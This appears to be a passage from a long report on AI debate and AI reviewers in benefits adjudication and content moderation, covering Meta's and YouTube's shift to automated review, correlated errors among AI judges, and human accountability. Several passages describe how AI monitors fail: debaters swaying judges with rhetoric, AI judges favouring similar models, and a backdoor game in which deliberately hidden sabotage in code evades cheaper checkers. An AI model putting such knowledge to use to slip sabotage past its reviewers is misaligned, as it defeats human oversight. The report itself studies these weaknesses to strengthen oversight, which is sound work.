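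Combining several people's judgments gave the best result. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the case after the debate added nothing. A panel of three needs three times the staff, so it suits only a small number of serious cases. People who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, so an agency could also send the less confident decisions to a colleague.

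Among the study's AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The third study tested whether debaters can win by rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to identify the culprit in a detective story after reading a debate about it. In most of the debates, one side used logical fallacies, jargon or extra length, or tried to shape readers' first impressions. These tricks shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. Only 30% of participants correctly said which side had used a trick, and those who did were less likely to vote for that side.

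The researchers kept only tricks that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so an average debater's rhetoric may have less effect. None of the four types of trick had a statistically significant effect on its own.

People were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63% against 41%). But there were only four stories, and the speaking order was fixed within each, so the gap may have arisen because the truthful side spoke first in the two easier ones.

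The most useful finding for adjudication is that participants who referred to physical evidence in their explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that debaters should have to quote the file and that officials should check the quotations before weighing the arguments.

Professional training may not protect officials from rhetoric. *Man and machine* (2026) lists experiments in which professional judges also gave undue weight to an initial figure, the framing of a question, or evidence that fitted their existing beliefs.

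### What carries over to appeals and benefits

Debate has its best record with long files. Two models can read all 480 pages when the official doesn't have time to, and software can verify every quotation. But an official who has time to read the file should probably do so, since Kenton and colleagues' AI judges did better with the text than with a debate about it.

Debate also suits appeals much better than routine decisions. In the experiments, each answer was equally likely to be right, whereas most of an agency's decisions are correct. Suppose judges who see a debate are right 88% of the time, as Khan and colleagues' were, whether or not the original decision was wrong:

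| Cases | Wrong before review | Corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 routine decisions | 50 | 44 | 114 | 120 |
| 1,000 appeals | 400 | 352 | 72 | 120 |

In routine decisions, debate more than doubles the number of errors, because it gives a model an incentive to attack a correct decision in 950 of the 1,000 cases. The harm would probably be smaller in practice, since reviewers demand more evidence when errors are rare. In appeals, the same judges remove 70% of the errors.

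Missing facts are a harder problem. Suppose the warehouse worker's surgeon wrote a second letter in December that never reached the agency. Neither model can quote it, so their debate may end in a confident but wrong refusal. The worker has the letter at home but doesn't know it matters. Records in other systems have similar gaps. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of criminal courts, reports that errors in administrative data are common and that simple rules could not explain 2% to 33% of decisions, depending on the judge.

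An agency can reduce this problem by sending the claimant the disputed points before anyone decides the claim. A question such as "Do you have any medical records from after November about how long you can stand?" is far more useful than a general invitation to submit evidence. The tool that Colorado tested drafts such questions. The experiments could not test how well this step would work, because nobody outside the debate held the decisive evidence.

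Contested rules are harder still, because every experiment relied on an answer key, but officials often disagree about the right answer. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* reports that two judges disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. If a debate persuades both judges to agree, the outcome is more consistent, but no experiment can show that it is more correct.

Debate can still separate disputes about facts from disputes about rules, so that a senior official can settle a rule once for many cases. Models may separate them better by cooperating than by competing. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a judge can verify, which improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average.

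### Better decisions or more decisions

Most of these studies measured accuracy, but agencies with backlogs usually want speed, and improving one does not necessarily improve the other. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who were given critiques found more flaws but did not work any faster.

Debate can slow reviewers down. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study spent about 11 minutes on each task. At that pace, 100 debates take about 18 hours and yield about seven more correct answers than people's first impressions, or one extra correct answer every 2.7 hours. That gain justifies the time for disability claims but not for deleted comments.

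Whether debate saves time depends on what it replaces. If an official needs half an hour to follow the debate about the warehouse worker and check the three pages, debate is eight times as fast as reading the whole file. But if officials were in practice skimming each file for ten minutes, debate takes three times as long, though it is probably more accurate.

After some debates, the official will still have to read the whole file. If that happens in one case in ten, the average time per case is 54 minutes (30 minutes for every debate plus a tenth of the four hours a full reading takes). An official can then decide about nine cases in an eight-hour day, compared with two by reading every file. A manager who divides the day by 30 minutes will set a quota of 16, and officials can meet it only by skipping the full reading in the cases that need it.

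## Can AI reviewers take the place of human ones?

Officials who can decide nine cases a day cannot keep up with a platform that makes millions of decisions. Some companies therefore use an AI reviewer, a system that checks another system's decisions without a person reading each case. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and people miss so many errors that even a mediocre one can do better. But if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks, it will approve those mistakes, and the company may not notice.

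### Meta replaces its reviewers

Meta has long used software to find and remove posts. It now also uses language models for checks that people used to make, and by June 2026 the models had taken over about half of its human review requests. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which summarises *Financial Times* reporting, adds that Meta planned to raise the share to nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year. Insiders told the newspaper that the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denies that this is the reason for the change.

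When Meta (2026) announced the plan in March, it promised to switch to the new systems only where they consistently did better than its existing methods, and to keep people for the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. It also said it would rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied moderators.

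Meta's main evidence is that its AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, which is roughly the error rate Meta reports for its removals in general. The AI would correctly remove 990 posts instead of 900. If "13% fewer mistakes" refers to the number of wrongful removals, the AI would wrongly remove 87 posts. If it refers to the share of removals that are wrong, the AI would wrongly remove about 94. Either way, the improvement is small for the people whose posts are removed.

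The average may also hide rules on which the AI does worse than people. Meta announced that in early tests, AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If the average gain is only 13%, the gains on some other rules must be much smaller, and a few could be losses. This is only an inference, since the two figures come from different tests, but Meta could settle it by publishing results for each rule and language.

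An AI reviewer's score also depends on whose decisions it is compared with. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. That is a sensible standard, but according to heise online, Meta trained the models partly on past human decisions in appeals. If reviewers regularly overlook an exception, as several did with the video about pregnancy drugs, a model can learn to overlook it too and still get a perfect score.

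It is also unclear which model Meta tested. The *Financial Times* reported that Meta had been using Google's Gemini and had told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. Meta gave the same figures, 13% and 10%, in July and November. In November it attributed them to its "latest tests" but did not name the model.

### What staff and users describe

In November 2026 Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the company's move to AI moderation had been "a mess". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports their complaints that the AI misses nuance, especially outside English, and takes down posts it shouldn't. They also described "skeleton teams". Harrison Dupré writes that some teams have half or two-thirds of their former staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that they shrank by half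 or two-thirds. An insider quoted in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* said there was too little oversight for such a rapid change.

These employees have seen the system from the inside, but they are anonymous and some may fear for their jobs. They can describe its mistakes but may not know whether human reviewers used to make more. The campaign group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. Part of that increase may be because more people know where to report a takedown.

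Appeals are a particular worry. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English to nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram until Meta flagged their accounts for deletion in March, alleging fraud. They appealed, and a week later Meta refused and said they could not ask for another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises the case from the *New York Times*, describes the appeal as automated. If it was, that seems to conflict with Meta's promise that people would make the final decision on such appeals. Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, the new models did not cause those bans, but a working appeal should have corrected a mistake by either kind of software.

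The number of moderators has fallen as well. Meta reported about 7,700 for the EU in March 2026 and about 5,900 in its next report, a drop of 23%, according to Social Media Today. TikTok's EU team grew by 64 in the first half of 2026, to 3,738, according to the same outlet, but was still 41% smaller than two years earlier. In August 2025, TikTok announced that it would lay off hundreds of moderators in London.

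TikTok points out that software already makes most of its removals. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 188 million videos worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them automatically. That figure leaves out harmful videos that were never removed, so it doesn't show what share of all harmful videos the software finds. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from what the software lets through.

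AI reviewers have a clear advantage where no suitable person was available. Kroet (2024), in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*, found that TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its older ones covered about 80 languages. A mediocre AI reviewer may be an improvement for a Maltese user, but it might replace a competent human reviewer for an Italian user.

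### YouTube's experience in 2020

When the pandemic sent reviewers home, YouTube had far fewer people to check the videos its software flagged. Every quarter, reviewers had normally found that millions of flagged videos broke no rule, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*. Without enough reviewers, YouTube could either flag fewer videos or let the software remove more of them unchecked, and it chose to let the software remove more.

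YouTube removed more than twice as many videos in the second quarter of 2020 as in the first. Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about four times as many as in the previous quarter, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. That share depends on who appeals, but reinstatements also grew faster than removals, so a larger share of all removed videos were mistakes that YouTube corrected.

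This was not a clean test of software against people, because YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled, and its software was much cruder than a 2026 language model. Other companies could copy some of YouTube's precautions. It mostly stopped giving users strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, and it assigned extra staff to appeals. As reviewers returned, YouTube put them where they would have the most impact, which would be harder for Meta because it is letting its reviewers go.

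### Why two checkers can miss the same errors

Software and a language model can both misread a joke for the same reason. Such correlated errors, mistakes that two reviewers or models tend to make on the same cases, limit how much a second check can help. If two checkers each miss the same share of errors,

share both miss = miss rate² + correlation × miss rate × (1 − miss rate)

This simplifies a formula from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). A correlation of 0 means the checkers' misses are unrelated, and 1 means they miss exactly the same errors. The table assumes each checker misses 10% of 1,000 errors.

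| Correlation | Errors both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (1%) | 90% |
| 0.26 | 33 (3.3%) | 67% |
| 0.5 | 55 (5.5%) | 45% |
| 1 | 100 (10%) | 0% |

If the two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, a reviewer that catches 90% of errors overall catches fewer than half of the errors the first checker missed. A company that tests its AI reviewer only on ordinary cases would therefore greatly overestimate how many of those missed errors it will catch.

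Language models' errors are correlated. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answers, beyond the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. More capable models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between them. A second model from another company may therefore repeat the first one's mistakes.

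Adding more models does not help as much as one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

independent votes = judges ÷ [1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation]

Nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. With the same correlation, a panel of a thousand would be equivalent to less than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 test items, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would all have been wrong on fewer than one item.

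A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the majority outvoted a correct answer on about one question in seven. An organisation could use such a panel better by sending disputed cases to a person instead of counting votes, unless the models disagree on nearly every case.

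Gorbett and colleagues tested whether using models from different families solves the problem. They used simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted barely changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

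The formula helps to explain why. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of errors both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each checker's miss rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces that share to 2.0%. A more accurate reviewer is often a better choice than a different one, but an organisation can only know this by testing both. The 15 models in the study had openly available weights, so the exact rates may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

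### How AI judges are biased

A reviewer's bias matters most when it favours the system under review. Language models tend to rate their own answers too highly, and Goel and colleagues found that they also favour models similar to themselves. The team had nine AI judges decide whether other models' answers to difficult questions were correct. One judge, a Qwen model, passed 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, even though the smaller Qwen model did worse on a multiple-choice version of the questions, getting 41% right to the Llama model's 51%.

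The multiple-choice version was a different test, so the gap between 71% and 41% doesn't measure the judge's leniency exactly. But all nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Human interviewers also tend to prefer candidates who resemble them. Across a thousand human moderators, however, different preferences partly cancel out, while a single model would apply the same bias to every case.

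Models may also say yes too often. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models directly whether claims were true. In just over half of the pairs, the two models' rates of accepting false claims added up to more than 100%. A company that asks its AI reviewer "Was this removal correct?" may therefore get a yes because of how it phrased the question. Also asking "Was this removal a mistake?" would expose some of these cases, because a reviewer that answers yes to both questions must be wrong about one of them.

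Other biases are specific to the task. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the judges saw a contradiction where there was none in about half of the mistakes on items that all nine got wrong. In a benefits agency, a reviewer with that habit might keep finding inconsistencies that aren't there and treat honest claimants as unreliable.

### AI review of AI-written code

Some of the best results for AI reviewers come from software development. In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while paid testers refused 13.6% of them. Even if a tester's misses were independent of the automated check's, adding the tester after the check would only reduce the share of dangerous commands that get through from 11% to 9.5%.

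The evidence from real projects is weaker because an AI model graded the harm in Anthropic's data. If the grader and the check missed the same harmful actions, the results would leave those actions out, and the check would look safer than it is.

Engels and colleagues estimated a 10% success rate for their backdoor game, which suggests that deliberately hidden flaws are probably harder to find than ordinary mistakes. A cheap model that catches ordinary bugs in an expensive model's code may therefore still miss sabotage.

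Another weakness appears when one model writes the program, the tests and the review, because it can repeat the same misunderstanding in all three. Suppose a company asks for software that pays staff "at the end of the month", meaning the last working day. The model takes this to mean the last calendar day and writes the code accordingly. Its tests check for the same day, so the code passes, and the model then approves it as reviewer. A payroll clerk who wrote a single test case for a month ending on a Sunday would have found the mistake.

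Developers can run a program to see whether it crashes or returns the wrong number, regardless of any model's assessment, but there is no similar test for whether a Facebook post is satire. Good results in code review are therefore only limited evidence that AI reviewers will do well in content moderation or benefits decisions.

### What a trustworthy arrangement needs

An AI reviewer should differ from the system it checks so that it makes different mistakes. Using a different method usually helps more than using a different brand of model. A second model that reads the same incomplete benefits file will miss the same absent document, while a query to the employer's payroll records might find it. Checking a suspended account's login history could show that hackers had taken it over. According to Constantin, hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, a festival organiser, and Meta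 deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She made no progress until the *New York Times* intervened.

The AI reviewer also needs to be tested on cases with known answers. These should include many that the first system got wrong, since the reviewer is there to catch those errors. The cases also have to be new, because a model trained on old appeals may do well on them by having seen the answers.

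Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared errors when nobody knows the right answers. They give two models both a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error, and nobody has to do the arithmetic to show it. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The test reveals six shared errors and misses the other four. Because it misses cases where both models are consistently wrong, a good result does not show that a reviewer is accurate.

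People should therefore still audit a random sample, without seeing what either system decided. Meta said in March that it had begun using AI to help measure how much rule-breaking content remains on its platforms. If similar models remove posts and estimate what was missed, abuse that neither recognises will stay on the platform without appearing in the statistics. Changes in how people label the samples can also move these figures. Meta's estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, which the company attributed to better training and procedures for its reviewers.

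Outsiders need access to the data, because a company that saves billions by using AI reviewers has an interest in finding that they work. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, welcomed the potential benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of moderators to horrific material. But they also asked for independent oversight, regular audits of actual performance, and publication of Meta's test results across different cultures and conflict zones. Outside researchers need more than averages to measure correlated errors. They have to know what each system decided in each case, and Goel and colleagues ask developers to release such records for this reason.

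Finally, someone must have the authority to stop the AI reviewer, and that person should not be responsible for the savings it brings. Meta says it monitors its models continuously and can adjust them quickly, but nobody acted for a month on its alert about the Colombian police cartoon. A rule set in advance, such as switching the reviewer off for any language in which its error rate passes a fixed limit, leaves less room for delay.

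### Keeping people who can do the work

Stopping an AI reviewer is only practical if something can take its place. Suppose a platform gets a million review requests a day and AI handles 90% of them. If the platform has kept just enough people for the rest, switching the AI off adds 900,000 cases to the backlog every day. Managers will be very reluctant to do that, even if the rules require it. The platform needs a fallback that doesn't depend on hiring thousands of people at short notice, such as returning to the previous model or leaving doubtful posts up until someone can read them.

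The people who remain may also get worse at the work. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors there found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before the centres adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so differences between the patients may explain some of the drop. But the doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within a few months.

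Organisations can lose skill even if no individual does. Meta measures its models against its most experienced reviewers, who presumably became experienced by deciding thousands of ordinary cases. If AI decides all the ordinary cases, Meta will have nobody to replace these reviewers when they leave. Meta also trains its models on human decisions, and it needs new ones because slang and politics keep changing. In 2020, YouTube described human review as necessary both to train its software and to check it. A company that stops producing new human decisions will have to train its next model on old ones or on the last model's output, including its mistakes.

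One remedy is to have people decide a small random share of cases from scratch, without seeing the AI's answer. If the platform with a million daily requests did this for 1% of them, at three minutes each, it would need about 63 eight-hour shifts a day. The platform could use these decisions both as an audit sample and as fresh training data, though it must not train and test a model on the same cases. Reviewers would also keep seeing ordinary posts alongside the strange and difficult ones the AI passes on, so they would remember what a normal case looks like.

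## What is lost when no person reads the case?

Suppose a benefits agency has met all these conditions, and its audits clearly show that 2,000 of every 100,000 decisions are wrong after human review, compared with 1,000 after AI review. If the agency still has a person decide every case, 1,000 more people per 100,000 will get the wrong decision. Anyone who wants a human reader then needs a reason other than accuracy, and that reason must outweigh the additional wrong decisions.

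### Being heard

One thing lost is respect for the claimant. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw wrote in 1981 that people need to explain and justify their actions, and that losing the chance to do so denies their self-worth. On this view, a claimant who loses after a hearing has still received something of value. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be.

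Part of this argument is out of date. When Huq examined it in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), government systems were mostly statistical tools that could not consider a reason nobody had planned for. A language model can now read a claimant's letter, ask a follow-up question and change its recommendation, but it can't give the claimant the experience of persuading another person.

Huq doubts that this experience is worth much. An official who assesses a claimant in a few minutes may humiliate or dislike them, and some people find it easier to confide in software because they don't feel judged. To someone without legal training, a court can be as baffling as an algorithm. These are good reasons not to assume that human decisions are dignified, but they don't show that nobody values a hearing.

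Letting claimants choose a human decision would add far fewer errors than giving everyone one. If people are wrong in 2% of cases and the AI in 1%, having people decide all 100,000 claims would add 1,000 errors. If only 5% of claimants ask for a person, the choice adds 50. Those errors would fall on people who accepted the risk, provided the agency told them about it.

### Mercy and unforeseen cases

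A person can also notice when a rule produces a cruel result. Suppose a claimant misses a deadline by two days while in intensive care, and the rules contain no exception. An accurate system refuses the claim, and an auditor marks the refusal as correct. The loss never appears in the error rate, which measures only whether decisions follow the rules.

Huq replies that mercy is discretionary, so nobody can have a right to it. Discretion also has a poor record. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and some studies found wider racial disparities.

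But Huq would also keep machines away from decisions with an ethical element. That is a large concession, because it is partly an ethical question whether an excuse is good enough or a joke amounts to incitement. An agency could have its software refer a case to an official whenever the claimant offers an excuse that no rule covers. If the official accepts the excuse, the agency can publish it as a new exception, so that the next person doesn't need a sympathetic reader.

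### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq takes one argument for human review from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it.

Huq accepts that the case is troubling but argues that a single rescue is weak evidence about the whole system, since reviewers also overturn correct decisions. In several studies, predictions became less accurate when probation officers overrode a risk assessment tool. Appeals can also make decisions less accurate. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents who persuade fallible officials to raise their children's deservedly low grades.

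Huq therefore proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. Privacy, equality and due process would add requirements that Huq leaves for later work. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes this as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

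This right would give people a claim against a system like Michigan's, but it would do little for the 1,000 people whose cases the accurate agency still gets wrong. A well-calibrated system decided their cases, which is all the right guarantees. They also need a way to get their own cases corrected, though the best reviewer for that may not be human.

### Do people find human decisions fairer?

In most experiments, people prefer a human to make the decision, and better performance by the machine does not always change their minds. In nine studies published in 2018, Bigman and Gray found that people objected to machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the outcomes were good. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

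Other results suggest that the preference for human decision-makers depends less on their being human than it seems. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked people to rate legal proceedings before human and AI judges. They rated those before human judges as fairer, largely because they expected human judges to be more accurate and thorough. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision people could understand. In a British experiment on visas and parking permits, Horvath and colleagues (2023) found that greater accuracy and a right of appeal made automated decisions seem fairer, while human involvement increased acceptance more than perceived fairness.

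Efendić and colleagues (2020) found that people trusted a slow prediction less if it came from an algorithm but more if it came from a person. A two-second human approval may therefore earn little trust from people who know how long it took. But these experiments concerned how long an answer took to appear, which is very different from waiting seven months for a disability benefit, and someone who needs the money for rent may well prefer the faster machine.

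Perceived fairness is also a risky guide to policy. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) tested scenarios about policing, school admissions and refugee placement. People rated decisions fairest when a person was heavily involved and used a machine's predictions, and least fair when they were fully automated. An organisation could exploit this by advertising a human reviewer who changes nothing. Favouring human judgment can also produce worse results. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that located defective water pipes. Huq reports that the people who took over found such pipes at a far lower rate.

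### Who takes the blame

People who demand a human reader often want someone to answer for the decision, but the wrong person may end up answering for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also known for weeks about a recurring blockage but kept the reactor running.

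In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

People do not always blame the operator. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. By the time the story became public, investigators had spent months on inquiries and traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form immediately after a highly publicised accident. They also seem more likely where the operator appeared able to intervene.

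A benefits reviewer, whose name is on the decision and who has an "override" button, fits that description well. Reviewers can still be at fault, as the Uber driver may have been, since a video was reportedly streaming on her phone. But an organisation that wants someone to answer for its system should name the person who approved it, sets the reviewers' quotas and can switch it off. That person does not need to read every case, just as a broker's chief executive certifies trading controls without seeing every order.

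### Individual appeals or system-wide accountability?

Mashaw argued for being heard, but also made one of the best arguments for looking beyond individual hearings. *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983) examined Social Security disability claims and described three ideals of a just decision. An agency can aim to apply its rules accurately and cheaply, to treat each claimant as a professional treats a client, or to judge between competing claims as a court does. Mashaw favoured the first for a programme of this size because training, clear instructions and quality checks affect every claim, while courts review only a few.

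In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) explains why automation further weakens hearings. Programmers can change a rule by accident when they translate it into code, so that thousands of people face a rule nobody adopted. According to a later presentation of the argument, *Technological Due Process* (2009), a claimant often cannot tell whether bad code or a wrong fact caused the refusal. Citron would partly replace the contest between claimant and agency with an inquisitorial model, in which officials themselves investigate the system's quality.

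Citron also finds a flaw in the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which can undervalue an investigation by judging it on a single case. Suppose it costs €300,000 to work out why a system refused someone €3,000. The investigation is a waste of money for that case alone, but if the same fault affected 4,000 people, the investigation protects €12 million.

Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that moderation at platform scale is a form of mass administration, and that giving users ever more individual appeals produces "accountability theatre". Douek wants regulators to concentrate on the decisions that platforms make before any post comes up for review. The proposals include annual moderation plans, compliance reports, quality assurance and audits.

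Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, agrees that moderation is a system but replies that individual cases are part of it. Treating systems and individual cases as alternatives could undo protections that users have only recently won. Audits and reports can also become mere show, since people who know they are being watched may learn to hide what they do. Klonick's most serious objection is to letting a government agency enforce an undefined standard of "quality" on citizens' speech.

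The evidence supports both of them. Meta granted 210 appeals over the Colombian cartoon without fixing the image bank, as Douek would predict. But quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals ran for years without any appreciable effect, while one woman's lawsuit stopped Robodebt. Which approach corrects more errors depends largely on whether the errors have a common cause. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 5,000 people, 10% of those who remain uncorrected appeal, and all of them win:

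| Approach | Errors corrected if 4,000 share a cause | Errors corrected if 200 share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals only | 500 | 500 |
| Fixing the cause and reopening the affected cases | 4,000 | 200 |
| Both | 4,100 | 680 |

Citron and Pasquale (2014) argue in *The Scored Society* that regulators should be able to test scoring systems and individuals should be able to challenge their scores.

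### Reopening every affected case

Suppose an agency has made 400,000 decisions, and an audit sample of 1,000 includes 20 wrongful refusals with the same cause. The software treats one-off compensation payments as monthly income. That suggests about 8,000 wrongful refusals in total. The agency switches off the rule and searches its logs, which show that the rule contributed to 12,000 refusals. It then recalculates each one:

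| Result | Cases | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant qualified | 7,000 | The agency pays what it owes, with an explanation |
| Another valid reason for refusal remains | 3,500 | The agency explains that reason and offers an appeal |
| A necessary fact is missing | 1,500 | An official asks the claimant for it and decides |

Officials need 750 hours to review the last group at half an hour per case. If the agency had waited for appeals and 10% of the 8,000 had appealed, about 7,200 would have received nothing. The agency also has to reverse the consequences of the refusals, such as penalties or the loss of another benefit. Robodebt was also a mass re-examination of old cases, so reopening a case should not leave anyone worse off without a hearing.

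All of this requires good records. Calo and Citron note in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) that early automated benefits systems lacked audit trails, so people could not find out why they had lost their benefits. For each decision, an agency needs to keep the facts it used, the software version, the rules that affected the outcome and any change a reviewer made. With a language model, there may be no single rule to search for, so the agency would have to run a corrected system on every case of the same kind and have people examine those where the answer changes.

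Correcting past errors requires the legal power to reopen decisions that nobody has appealed. The US Social Security Administration can generally reopen a disability insurance decision for any reason within a year and for good cause within four, but a new interpretation of the law does not count as good cause. In Britain, officials who moved people to a new sickness benefit from 2011 often failed to check whether those people qualified for its income-related part. The government later reviewed about 600,000 cases and paid about £613 million to some 118,000 people. At first it said the law let it pay arrears only from October 2014, but it changed its position in 2018 after a legal challenge.

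Private companies have less reason to look for such errors, and outsiders can rarely do so. Masaar's *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (2026) points out that the affected person sees only the outcome, while the company controls the records that would explain it. A regulator or court would therefore need the power to obtain those records and order the company to reopen a whole group of cases.

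The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, published eight recommendations on automated moderation in July 2026. It wants companies to:

- use automation to help human moderators, not replace them
- disclose when and how they use it
- audit it regularly for bias, especially in less-resourced languages and conflict zones
- let users appeal and explain the context, with prompt decisions by human moderators
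- assess the effects on human rights and publish the results
- hold their vendors to the same principles.

The other two ask lawmakers not to mandate automated moderation and not to dictate platforms' design choices.

EFF's recommendations include audits and individual appeals but do not connect them. EFF cites leaked documents showing that Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. If an audit found a similar failure today, each user would still have to appeal under these recommendations. Requiring platforms to reopen the affected removals would restore those posts without telling platforms how to design their software. Platforms would have to keep removed posts long enough for an audit to find the fault, which would also help preserve evidence of serious crimes. Human Rights Watch, quoted by EFF, warned in 2020 that nobody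 could know how much of that evidence was disappearing.
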